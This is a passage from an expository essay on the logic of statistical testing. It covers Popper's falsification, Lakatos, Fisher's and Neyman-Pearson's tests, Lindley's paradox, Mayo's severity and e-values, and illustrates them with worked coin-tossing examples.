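Scientists can reduce the problem by checking the auxiliary assumptions separately or replacing them. Suppose the physicist, whose probability for relativity is now 0.78, repeats the test with a new apparatus that she is 95 per cent sure is sound, and again uses 0.5 for the other cases. A second positive result would lower the probability of relativity to 0.15, and a negative one would raise it to 0.88. A failed prediction is less likely to be due to a faulty apparatus if she has checked the apparatus well.

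Popper could not have used this calculation. As *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2019) explains, he denied that scientists look for highly probable hypotheses and gave universal theories a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. He wanted bold conjectures and severe attempts to refute them, an idea Mayo later developed into her account of severe testing.

### When a rescue is legitimate

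Popper relied on rules about how scientists should behave, not on probabilities. He admitted that people can always save a theory by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition, or questioning the competence of the experimenter or the theorist. Logic allows all of this, so he proposed a rule against it. Under this rule, scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theoretical system easier to falsify by ruling out more than before.

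The rule can be hard to apply. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the contraction hypothesis, which he thought had no testable consequences of its own. He later accepted the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's correction that it did have some, and claimed only that it was less testable than special relativity. He also made an exception that let scientists attribute a measurement to error if nobody could repeat it, as physicists had done with Miller's result.

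The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had studied Popper's work closely, thought we should judge a series of theories rather than one theory at a time. In what he called a research programme, scientists protect a hard core of central claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. A change is *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. The programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that are already known.

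When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were testable when he made them. But if Newton's supporters had then added a dust cloud that hid Vulcan, and then a reason why nobody could detect the cloud, the research programme would have been degenerating.

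Lakatos's criterion is better for describing a long record than for interpreting a single failed prediction. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that it has no time limit, so supporters of a declining programme can always say it will recover. Lakatos accepted that it can be rational to stay with such a programme, as long as one admits how badly it is doing. He also held that even falsification depends on having a rival, because scientists do not falsify a theory until they have a better one.

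Lutz (2025) argues in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* that the evidence disconfirms creationism unless its defenders protect it by modifying other theories, in which case it is no longer testable. He thinks we should judge a theory's testability by how it affects what we expect to observe.

### Why the inference fails with probabilities

Even if we could be sure of every auxiliary assumption, modus tollens would not apply to a hypothesis that only makes an observation improbable. The tempting substitute is this:

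If H is true, E probably does not occur. E occurs. Therefore H is probably false.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen gave a well-known counterexample in 1994. If a person is an American, that person is probably not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress. Therefore, this person is probably not an American. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because only American citizens can sit in Congress. Membership is extremely improbable under the hypothesis that the person is an American, since only about 1.6 Americans in a million are members, yet it proves that hypothesis.

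The long form of Bayes' rule shows why falsification weakens when predictions are only probable. Let h be the prior of H, e the probability of the observation if H is true, and r its probability if H is false. If e is zero, the posterior is zero for any r above zero. Now suppose e is one in a million and h is 0.5. If r is 1, the posterior is about one in a million. If r is also one in a million, the posterior is still 0.5. If r is one in a billion, it is 0.999. For any e above zero, however small, the posterior can be almost anything until we know r, so the fact that an observation is very improbable under H does not by itself make H improbable.

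Sober contrasts this with *modus ponens*, the inference from "if X, then Y" and "X" to "Y", which does have a probabilistic form. If Y is very probable given X, and we learn X and nothing else that bears on Y, then Y becomes very probable. As the probability approaches 1, the argument approaches the deductive one. Modus tollens has no such gradual transition, so demanding a smaller probability doesn't repair the argument.

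Sober criticises the biologist Richard Dawkins for proposing to reject any theory on which life had less than a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of arising on earth, a limit based on Dawkins's estimate of the number of planets in the universe. Sober replies that the share of planets with life would give only the average chance per planet, and the earth may have been less favourable than average. He finds a similar mistake in the biochemist Michael Behe's case against evolution. Behe moves between the claim that natural selection cannot produce certain complex systems and the claim that it is unlikely to. The existence of such systems would refute the theory of evolution if the theory ruled them out, but if it only makes them improbable, Behe also has to say how probable they would be if someone had designed them, and he does not.

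This criticism also applies to significance tests, which Fisher, according to *Statistics, Foundations of*, presented as an analogue of modus tollens.

### Popper's rule for probability hypotheses

Popper recognised this problem in his own theory. A fair coin has some chance of producing any finite run, so no run contradicts the hypothesis that it is fair. Observing more strange runs does not change this, because together they form one longer run, which is also possible. Fairness does imply that tails will come up eventually, but however many heads we see, tails may still come up later. Existence claims are impossible to refute for the same reason. Popper admitted that the problem looked like "a fatal blow" to his views, since physicists clearly do test probability hypotheses and reject some of them.

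He pointed out that, without some restriction, chance could explain anything. Suppose particles move entirely at random. If the universe lasts long enough, they will almost certainly all happen to move as the law of gravity requires for some period. We could then say that we live in such a period and that there is no law.

His answer was another rule of method: scientists should never treat a systematic deviation as a series of accidents if they can predict and reproduce it. The rule still allows rare events. All the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it, but a physicist who saw this happen could not make it happen again, and so could not tell whether the observation was a mistake. One run of 60 heads in 100 tosses is therefore compatible with a fair coin. If the same coin gave 60 heads in each of ten such runs, we should reject fairness, because a fair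 coin has less than one chance in a billion of straying that far from half heads in 1,000 tosses.

Popper's rule requires us to neglect very small probabilities, which raises the question of how small. He argued that the exact threshold hardly matters when there are enough individual events. If we treat as forbidden the most extreme results of 100 tosses of a fair coin, up to a total probability of one in a thousand, we allow between about 34 and 66 heads. If we neglect only one chance in a million, we allow between about 26 and 74. But with 10^20 tosses, comparable to the number of molecules in a few cubic centimetres of air, both thresholds would require the share of heads to be within about 0.0000000003 of one half, and no ordinary measurement could distinguish them. This explains why physicists can treat the pressure of a gas as exactly predictable, but it doesn't tell us which threshold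 to use for 100 tosses. Popper later added that outside such extreme cases scientists need "very subtle statistical methods".

Another objection to the rule is that ten runs of 100 tosses are also one run of 1,000. By Popper's own argument, repetition therefore makes the result less probable if the coin is fair, but doesn't contradict the hypothesis that it is fair. Popper could reply that he was proposing a decision and not a proof, but modus tollens no longer supports that decision.

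It is also unclear what counts as a systematic deviation. Popper observed that for any finite sequence of noughts and ones, we can find a mathematical rule that produces it, so we can find a pattern in any sequence of tosses once we have seen it. Repeating the tosses helps, because a pattern we made up to fit one run will almost certainly fail to appear in the next. But when we test the next run for that pattern, we have in mind a rival to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, even if we did not have one at the start. And if we can't repeat the event, Popper's rule does not let us reject the hypothesis.

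### Gillies's falsifying rule

The philosopher Donald Gillies also used falsifiability to connect probability with experience, but his rule can apply to a single sample. In 1972 Popper welcomed the rule as a most important contribution to the problem. Roughly, we work out how some measurable quantity would be distributed if the hypothesis were true. The distribution must have a "head" of relatively probable values and "tails" of relatively improbable ones. If the tails have a small total probability, conventionally less than 5 per cent, and the observed value falls in them, we treat the hypothesis as falsified.

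In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of getting either 39 heads or fewer or 61 or more is 0.035. Including 40 and 60 raises it to 0.057. So under the 5 per cent convention, 61 heads falsify fairness but 60 do not. The rule also avoids the puzzle about exact sequences. Every sequence is equally probable, so their distribution has no tails and we can't use it to falsify anything. The rule seems to work without a rival hypothesis.

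Gillies's rule does, however, falsify some true hypotheses. If many people each toss a fair coin 100 times, about 3.5 per cent of them will have to reject the hypothesis that their coin is fair. Modus tollens rejects a true hypothesis only if one of the premises is false. Anyone who uses Gillies's rule therefore has to treat a falsification as provisional.

A more serious objection, which Neyman raised and the philosopher Michael Redhead developed, is that different choices of what to measure can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose we toss a coin 100 times and count how many tosses match some written sequence of heads and tails. If the coin is fair, this count has the same distribution as the number of heads, whichever sequence we use. If the sequence matches every toss, the count is 100 and we must reject fairness. If it matches half of them, the count is 50, the most probable value. So for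 any result, we can choose one sequence that leads us to reject fairness and another that doesn't.

Choosing the quantity before the tosses prevents us from picking one to suit the result, but we still need a reason for the choice. We usually count heads because we suspect the coin may favour one side. If we suspected that it tended to alternate, we would count how often the result changed from one toss to the next. A sequence that strictly alternates passes the test if we count heads and fails it if we count changes. We do not have to give the rival a probability in either case, but we do need some idea of how the hypothesis might be false.

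Neyman also showed that for continuous quantities, changing the scale can move a value from a region of low probability density to one of high density, so that it no longer falsifies the hypothesis. Albert (2002), in *Resolving Neyman's Paradox*, argues that this does not defeat statistical falsification. Even if he is right, we still have to choose between counting heads and counting changes.

Neyman and Pearson solved this by naming the alternatives and choosing the rejection region that gives the best chance of detecting them. Gillies objected that this restricts the alternatives artificially, and he thought statisticians should give up Neyman and Pearson's theory rather than his rule. The two approaches disagree even about our original coin. If the only alternative is a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, Neyman and Pearson's method at the 5 per cent level rejects fairness at 59 heads or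 more, and therefore at 60. It does not reject fairness at 30 heads, because the 0.6 coin makes that result even less probable than a fair coin does. Gillies's rule rejects fairness at 30 heads but not at 60.

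## Rejecting a null hypothesis

A significance test starts from one fully specified hypothesis, the null hypothesis, and requires neither a prior nor a stated alternative. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, traces the earliest recorded example to John Arbuthnot in 1710. Arbuthnot's null hypothesis was that a London baby was equally likely to be a boy or a girl. He found that boys had outnumbered girls in each of 82 successive years. If his hypothesis were true, the probability of this would be about 2^-82, or 2 × 10^-25, and he concluded that something other than chance was responsible. Fisher's 1925 textbook made significance tests a routine part of research.

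### Fisher's test on the coin

We first state the null hypothesis, which for the 60 heads in 100 tosses is that the coin is fair. Then we choose a *test statistic*, a number calculated from the data. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, require that larger values mean the data are more inconsistent with the null hypothesis, and that we know how probable each value is if that hypothesis is true. The distance between the number of heads and 50 meets both requirements, and here it is 10.

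We then add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as ours. A fair coin gives 60 heads or more with probability 0.028, and 40 or fewer with the same probability, so the p-value is 0.057. This is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which Fisher called arbitrary but convenient, so we do not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

The final step is Fisher's disjunction, that either a rare chance has occurred or the hypothesis is false. Mayo and Cox add that one of the test's other assumptions may be wrong. For example, if each toss had a 0.6 chance of repeating the previous result, a coin with no preference for heads would differ from 50 heads by 10 or more about 12 per cent of the time, so a p-value of 0.057 would overstate how unusual the result was. Fisher's reasoning also resembles the invalid probabilistic modus tollens. Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of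 Significance*, judged it far more cogent than Fisher's critics had realised, but not cogent enough to support the conclusions researchers draw from it.

### How a rival enters through the statistic

It is not obvious why we should count results more extreme than the one we observed. In *The Notorious N.H.S.T. presents*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks why, if we see 60 heads in 100 tosses, we don't calculate the probability of a result close to 60, such as 58 to 62. For a fair coin, that probability is 0.061.

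One answer is that the tail area does not depend on the scale. If we square the distance from 50, the same results remain at least as extreme as ours, so the p-value stays the same. Saint-Mont quotes A. W. F. Edwards's argument that, for this reason, someone who tests a null hypothesis without specifying an alternative is virtually forced to use the tail area. Another answer is that if we reject only when p is 0.05 or less, we reject a true null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. Gelman thinks this is too weak a justification for treating p-values as measures of evidence.

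The statistician Radford Neal gave a different answer in a comment on Gelman's post. He thinks p-values make most sense in a "pure significance test", which has a null hypothesis but no clearly formulated alternative. We choose a statistic whose more extreme values might well be more plausible under some vaguely defined alternative than under the null hypothesis. This alternative guides the choice of statistic, although nobody gives it a probability distribution.

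Suppose the 100 tosses included 60 heads and the result changed 50 times from one toss to the next. The p-value depends on whether we test the number of heads or the number of changes.

| Test statistic | Departure from fairness that it detects | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | The coin favours heads | 0.028 |
| Distance of the number of heads from 50 | The coin favours one side | 0.057 |
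| Closeness of the number of heads to 50 | Somebody invented results that look fair | 0.96 |
| Distance of the number of changes from 49.5 | Tosses tend to repeat or alternate | 1 |

Fisher's best-known example works the same way. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She tries eight cups, knowing that four are of each kind. If she is guessing, she has a 1 in 70 chance of classifying them all correctly, so a perfect score gives a p-value of 0.014. As *Statistics, Foundations of* points out, we can't calculate the probability of a perfect score if she has the skill, because she doesn't claim any particular level of skill. We can only say that more correct answers suggest more skill.

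Neal also showed that a badly chosen direction makes the p-value meaningless. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the only alternatives are that this interval is shifted left or right. If we use the distance of x from zero as our statistic, a value of 0.99 gives p = 0.01. But 0.99 has the same probability density under the null hypothesis as under every alternative whose interval contains it, so the observation is no evidence for any of them.

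### Neyman and Pearson name the alternative

Neyman and Pearson wanted a reason for choosing one test over another. As *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) recounts, they argued that one should not even consider a null hypothesis without at least one plausible alternative. In their method, before seeing the data, we state the alternative and choose a *rejection region*, the set of results for which we will reject the null hypothesis. We can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its probability is α. A type II error is failing to reject it when the alternative is true, and its probability is β. The test's *power*, 1 − β, is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true.

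Neyman and Pearson fixed α and looked for the rejection region with the greatest power. They proved that, when both hypotheses are simple, we can build this region by adding the results with the highest likelihood ratios in favour of the alternative until we reach the permitted α. The 5 per cent test of fairness against the 0.6 coin rejects at 59 heads or more and has an actual α of 0.044. The region is the same for any alternative with a chance of heads above 1/2, but the test's power depends on that chance.

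| True chance of heads | Power with 100 tosses | Approximate number of tosses for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.07 | 15,500 |
| 0.55 | 0.24 | 620 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 37 |

The table shows why failing to reject a hypothesis does not support it. If we get 58 heads, we do not reject fairness, but the test would also fail to reject fairness 76 per cent of the time if the coin had a 0.55 chance of heads. Mayo and Cox report that Neyman thought it "dangerous" to treat a result as confirming the null hypothesis when the test had little chance of detecting an important discrepancy. He thought the situation was radically different when the test had a good chance of detecting one. The same distinction applies when interpreting a non-significant AI trial.

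Power also affects how strongly a rejection counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. Bayarri and colleagues divide power, the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, by α, the probability of rejecting it when the null is true. This ratio is about 14 for the 0.6 coin and about 5 for the 0.55 coin. They describe how geneticists used the ratio to set a threshold in 2007. The geneticists put the odds against any particular link between a gene and a disease at about 100,000 to 1, assumed a power of 0.5, and wanted a claimed discovery to have odds of 10 to 1 in its favour. They therefore needed an α of 5 × 10^-7. With this threshold they reported 21 links, and later studies replicated virtually all of them.

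*A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) emphasises that a Neyman–Pearson test produces a decision, whereas Fisher's p-value is meant to measure evidence. The decision can be a poor guide to the evidence. If the only alternative to a fair coin is one with a 0.8 chance of heads, the 5 per cent test still rejects fairness at 60 heads, although a fair coin is 4,700 times as likely to give that result. The encyclopedia article gives a similar example with a ratio of 400 and attributes the problem to fixing α first. If we instead minimise a weighted sum of the two error probabilities, we reject the null hypothesis only when the likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative exceeds the relative seriousness of the errors. When the errors are equally serious and the alternative is the 0.8 coin, we reject fairness only at 67 or more heads.

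### Lindley's paradox

With 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses, the two-sided p-value is about 0.047, so a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A Bayesian who spreads the prior for "not fair" evenly over all chances of heads reaches the opposite conclusion. A fair coin gives exactly 5,100 heads with probability 0.00108, while the average probability of that result over all the other chances of heads is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 11 in favour of fairness, which raises the probability that the coin is fair from a prior of 0.5 to 0.92.

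The Bayesian result comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior for "not fair". Only coins with a chance of heads between 0.5 and 0.52 fit the data better than a fair coin does, and they make up just 2 per cent of that prior. If the number of tosses grows and the p-value stays about the same, this interval gets narrower.

| Heads and tosses | p-value | Best-fitting rival against fairness | Fairness against the uniform prior |
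|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 0.057 | 7.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5,100 in 10,000 | 0.047 | 7.4 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 501,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.046 | 7.4 to 1 | 108 to 1 |

The last column grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, explains that at a fixed significance level, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis grows without limit as the sample grows, for almost any choice of prior. He cites a test of extrasensory perception that gave a p-value of 0.003 but a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no such ability.

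Someone using Fisher's test concludes that the coin is slightly biased. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its chance of heads runs from about 0.5002 to 0.5198, which just excludes 0.5. The Bayesian concludes that exact fairness explains the data better than a bias that could have taken any value. These conclusions can both be correct because the two methods measure different things. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that the p-value depends only on the null hypothesis and its sampling distribution, while the Bayes factor compares that hypothesis with an average over the alternative.

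The Bayesian conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. If unfair coins are equally likely to have any chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, the same 5,100 heads favour unfairness by about 2.3 to 1. This prior is more sensible than the uniform one for a manufacturer whose unfair coins are always nearly fair. In significance testing, many statisticians think we should demand a smaller p-value as the sample grows. Saint-Mont agrees, and this is compatible with both Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's.

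*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) proposes replacing the exact null hypothesis with a range of acceptable values. If "fair" means a chance of heads between 0.49 and 0.51, then 5,100 heads do not count against it under either method. But a range does not always remove the conflict. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that a Bayesian can spread the null hypothesis's prior over a small interval without much affecting the paradox. The conflict comes from giving a large share of the prior to values at or very near 0.5. If we use a single uniform prior, the posterior probability that the coin does not favour heads is about 0.023, the same as the one-sided p-value. Berger (2003) likewise finds that the two approaches disagree mainly about precise hypotheses and often give similar numbers for one-sided ones.

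### How much evidence is a p-value of 0.057?

For the 60 heads, the p-value alone limits the Bayes factor against fairness to about 2.3 to 1, provided we restrict the rivals. Vladimir Vovk published the formula for this limit in 1993, and *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) popularised it. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere, though this is only approximately true for 100 coin tosses. Suppose their density under the rival is ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1. Small p-values are then more common than large ones, and a smaller ξ makes very small ones more common still.

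The Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is the ratio of the two densities, so it is also ξp^(ξ−1). For p below about 0.37 it is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, which gives the limit of 1 / (−e × p × ln p). For p = 0.057 the best ξ is about 0.35. A rival with this ξ would give a p-value below 0.05 about 35 per cent of the time. Sellke and his coauthors also proved the limit for a wider class of rivals, roughly those under which p-values become more concentrated near zero as we look at smaller and smaller values.

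Other rival hypotheses can exceed the limit, as the 0.6 coin does. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares the formula with one by Held and Ott, who assumed a different family of distributions for the p-value. At p = 0.05 their limit is 7.55 to 1 instead of 2.45 to 1. The figure of 2.3 to 1 is therefore a fair summary if we have no particular reason to expect p-values near 0.057, but stronger evidence is possible.

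Bayarri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. There were 74 infections among 8,198 people who received a placebo and 51 among 8,197 who received the vaccine, for a one-sided p-value of 0.02. With a prior based on the trial team's expectations, the Bayes factor in favor of an effect was 4, and no prior could raise it above 8.35, though many people would read the p-value as odds of 50 to 1 that the vaccine works.

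Defenders of significance tests reply that p-values were never meant to match posterior probabilities. George Casella and Roger Berger objected that putting half the prior on an exact value biases the comparison in favour of the null hypothesis. The statistician Stephen Senn added that Bayesians can disagree just as sharply with one another. In his example, two scientists agree on how likely a drug is to help and how much good it would do. The first thinks that if the drug doesn't help it may do harm, and the second thinks it would then do nothing. After the same trial, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the first puts the probability that the drug has no benefit at 1/20, and the second puts it at 19/20. Senn's example weakens the case for judging p-values by one Bayesian calculation, but also shows how much the evidence depends on the alternatives, which a p-value leaves out.

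### Objections and the error-statistical replies

In *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test*, Rozeboom (1960) imagines a psychology student who measures how much a training method helps people learn. The accepted theory predicts an effect of 0, and a rival theory predicts 10. The student measures 8.5, with a standard error of 5. This is 1.7 standard errors from 0, short of the 2.09 he needs for significance, so he reports that the experiment supports the accepted theory. If he had taken 10 as the null hypothesis, his result would have been only 0.3 standard errors away, and he could have reported support for the rival. Rozeboom thought it strange that the verdict depended on which theory most psychologists already believed.

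He also objected to treating belief as a decision. A result of 1.7 means much the same as one of 2.1, but the test puts them on opposite sides of a cutoff, and a researcher with a greater tolerance for error would set the cutoff elsewhere. He thought scientists need to know how probable a hypothesis is given the data.

Mayo and Cox avoid part of this criticism by reporting the p-value itself and treating acceptance and rejection only as a way of interpreting it. Error statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would mislead us, would also say that the student should not have claimed support for the accepted theory, because his test had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 10. But they don't accept Rozeboom's demand for a probability of the hypothesis, because they think a test should measure how well the data have probed a claim.

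Jacob Cohen complained in 1994 that researchers misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. He also argued that a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is nearly always false. For example, no real coin is perfectly fair, and if a coin's chance of heads is 0.501, about 1.5 million tosses give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting fairness in a one-sided test. Saint-Mont reports Paul Meehl's observation that because such null hypotheses are nearly always false, theories in psychology are too easy to support. Psychologists usually test the hypothesis of no effect and count its rejection in favour of their theory, so better measurements make the theory easier to support. In physics, better measurements make the test harder to pass, because physicists usually test the theory's own numerical prediction. Error statisticians reply that a rejection alone does not justify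 a claim about the size of an effect, let alone the theory that predicted it.

Jeffreys objected to the tail area because it counts results that did not happen. In an example from Saint-Mont, small values count against a hypothesis, and two hypotheses both give the observed value a probability of 0.02. The first gives all smaller values a total probability of 0.01, and the second gives them 0.40. The p-values are therefore 0.03 and 0.42, so a 5 per cent test rejects only the first hypothesis, even though the smaller values it made improbable did not occur. Mayo replies that the improbability of one exact result is a poor sign that a hypothesis is wrong if more extreme results would be common under it.

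A commenter on Gelman's post attacked this reply with another example. The data have a probability of 0.00000001 under the null hypothesis and 0.9 under the only rival, but the null hypothesis gives larger values a probability of 0.15. A tail-area test would therefore not count the data as unusual, even though they overwhelmingly favour the rival. Neyman and Pearson's method would handle this case correctly because it ranks results by their likelihood ratio rather than their size, but that ratio can be calculated only because the example specifies a rival.

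### Deciding when to stop

A p-value also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose one person decides to toss a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. Another decides to toss until the fortieth tail, which comes on the hundredth toss. In a one-sided test for a bias towards heads, the p-value is 0.028 in the first case and 0.022 in the second. A test at the 2.5 per cent level therefore rejects fairness only in the second case, although both people saw 60 heads and 40 tails. The likelihood ratio between any two values for the chance of heads is the same in both cases, because each stopping rule multiplies the two likelihoods by the same factor, which cancels. Critics therefore object that significance testing lets an experimenter's private intentions change the evidence.

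Error statisticians reply that the plan affects how often the procedure misleads us. Someone who checks a true null hypothesis once at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it. If the statistic is normally distributed and the checks are equally spaced, the chance rises to about 8 per cent with two checks, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten. Bayarri and colleagues note that a researcher with unlimited money who ignored this problem could be certain of eventually rejecting any true null hypothesis.

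The usual solution is to divide the permitted error among checks planned in advance, but this can have an odd result. The statistician Jerome Cornfield imagined a researcher who narrowly misses significance and asks how many more observations would help. Cornfield answered that if the first test used the whole 5 per cent, no amount of further data can justify a rejection at that level. A researcher with our 60 heads is in nearly this position, because the first test already had a 3.5 per cent chance of rejecting a fair coin.

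A likelihood ratio gives some protection against such a researcher. If we fix a rival hypothesis in advance and the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the ratio in the rival's favour ever reaches s is at most 1/s, however long we keep tossing. Betting scores use this property to let researchers stop whenever they like. The protection disappears if we choose the best-fitting rival after each toss, because the ratio in favour of the latest choice will eventually exceed any limit. Error statisticians are therefore right that a report of the final likelihoods can mislead us if it omits how the researcher chose the rival.

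### Severity

Mayo's account of *severity* is meant to show which claims a test result supports. Data support a claim if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false. The account applies the reasoning behind the p-value to claims about the size of a discrepancy.

The 60 heads agree with the claim that the coin's chance of heads is greater than 0.55. To calculate the severity, we suppose that the claim is only just false, so that the chance is exactly 0.55, and find the probability of fewer than 60 heads, which is 0.82. A chance lower than 0.55 would make fewer than 60 heads even more probable, so the probability is at least 0.82 if the claim is false. For the claim that the chance is greater than 0.5, the severity is 0.97, which is one minus the one-sided p-value. For the claim that it is greater than 0.6, the severity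 is 0.46. The result is therefore good evidence that the coin favours heads, weaker evidence that its chance of heads is above 0.55, and poor evidence that it is above 0.6.

We can also use severity to decide what to conclude when a test does not reject the null hypothesis. After 52 heads, the claim that the chance of heads is below 0.6 has a severity of 0.94, because a coin with a chance of 0.6 would probably have given more than 52. The claim that the chance is below 0.55 has a severity of only 0.69. After 5,100 heads, the claims that the chance is above 0.5 and that it is below 0.52 each have a severity of about 0.98. An error statistician can therefore reject the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair and still say that any bias is small, which makes Lindley's paradox much less of a problem.

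These calculations hold only within the Bernoulli class. Severity is not the probability that a claim is true. If the coin came from the batch with one 0.6 coin in every 1,000, the probability that its chance of heads exceeds 0.55 is 0.7 per cent after the 60 heads, but the severity of that claim is still 0.82. Mayo accepts such differences because she wants to measure how well the data have tested a claim. A casino owner deciding whether to keep the coin would also need to know about the batch.

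## Betting against a single model: e-values and the implied alternative

A likelihood ratio protects against an experimenter who stops collecting data at a convenient moment, provided that the experimenter fixed the rival hypothesis in advance. Statisticians have recently built a general method on this property. They treat a hypothesis as an offer to sell bets at fair prices, and measure the evidence against it by how much money a bettor makes. Ramdas and Wang (2025) write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the term "e-value" is only about five years old, although the idea has appeared in statistics, often unnamed, for most of a century.

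### A bet at fair prices

Someone who says that a coin is fair should be willing to sell us, for £1, any payoff whose expected value is £1 if the coin is fair. We choose the payoff before the tosses. It can be zero but never negative, so we can't lose more than our stake. An *e-value* is the amount that such a payoff turns out to be worth. In symbols, it is the value of a function E of the data x, where

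E(x) ≥ 0 for every possible x, and the expected value of E is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

If the hypothesis is true, we should not expect to make money by betting against it. If we multiply our stake many times, we have a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The money can be imaginary. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He likes the language of betting partly because everyone knows that a bettor can win by luck.

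A likelihood ratio always qualifies as an e-value. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the hypothesis and q(x) its probability under any rival. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of q/p is

Σ p(x) × q(x) / p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The sum is 1 because q is a probability distribution. The rival does not have to be true, or even plausible.

On each toss of the coin, a bettor who has settled on a 0.6 chance of heads puts 60 per cent of her money on heads and 40 per cent on tails. At fair prices the winning side pays double, so heads multiplies her money by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails she has 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5 times her initial stake.

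A bettor who settled on 0.7 multiplies his money by 1.4 after each head and by 0.6 after each tail. After 60 heads and 40 tails, he has 0.78 times his stake. The coin favoured heads, as he expected, but he bet too heavily, so the tails cost him more than the heads earned.

Another bettor, who does not know which chance of heads to back, splits her stake evenly among all chances from 0 to 1 and lets each part grow or shrink separately. She ends with about 0.91 times her stake. Her bet is also valid, because a weighted average of e-values is itself an e-value (Vovk and Wang 2020, *E-values*).

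### Why the bettor may stop at any time

Suppose the coin is fair and a bettor plans to stop as soon as she has 20 times her stake. The game is fair, and she can't make it favourable by choosing when to stop, as long as she decides from the tosses she has already seen. Her expected final wealth is therefore at most her stake. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times her stake, those cases alone would bring her expected wealth above her stake. So her chance is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays.

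This is *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If K_t is the bettor's wealth after t rounds and the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(K_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

This limit covers the whole game, so the bettor may look after each toss and stop whenever she likes, whereas repeated significance tests have no such limit.

An *e-process* is a running payoff whose expected value is at most 1 whenever we stop, if the hypothesis is true. The decision to stop can depend only on the data seen so far. Designing a separate e-value for each sample size is not enough, because we could then wait for one that happened to be large and stop there. Multiplying the payoffs of successive bets does give an e-process, provided that each bet is fair given the earlier data.

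Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe an imaginary clinical trial in which researchers plan to treat 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1. Their boss finds this promising and pays for another 30 patients. The researchers can't calculate a valid ordinary p-value from all 80 patients, because they would have stopped at 50 if the first result had been different. With e-values, they can place a new bet on the results from the 30 additional patients and multiply the two payoffs.

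A bettor who combines her results by multiplying them must still report her losses. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 chemicals at the 5 per cent level and gets a significant result only on the last. If she staked $1 on each test, she lost the first 19 bets and the last paid $20, so she turned $20 into $20 and has no evidence. He adds that this accounting may be unfair if the first 19 results were promising. If she had used graded payoffs instead of all-or-nothing bets, and those 19 payoffs had been slightly above 1, the product of all 20 could be reasonably large.

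Shafer also uses betting to test a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. A sceptic starts with $1, buys a payoff each day at the price the forecast implies, and reinvests what he has. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster. The sceptic only has to choose a bet each day, so he doesn't need a complete rival theory of the weather.

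### Choosing the rival too late

The bettor doesn't have to believe the alternative hypothesis, but has to choose it before seeing the tosses, because after 60 heads in 100 tosses anyone can work out that 0.6 would have been the best probability of heads to bet on. The table shows what different bettors receive for various results and what they would expect to receive if the coin were fair.

| Bettor | 40 heads | 50 heads | 60 heads | 70 heads | Expected payoff from a fair coin |
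|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.6 in advance | 0.002 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 430 | 1 |
| Fixed 0.7 in advance | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.78 | 3,700 | 1 |
| Spread the stake over all chances | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 430 | 1 |
| Picks the best chance afterwards | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 3,700 | 13.2 |

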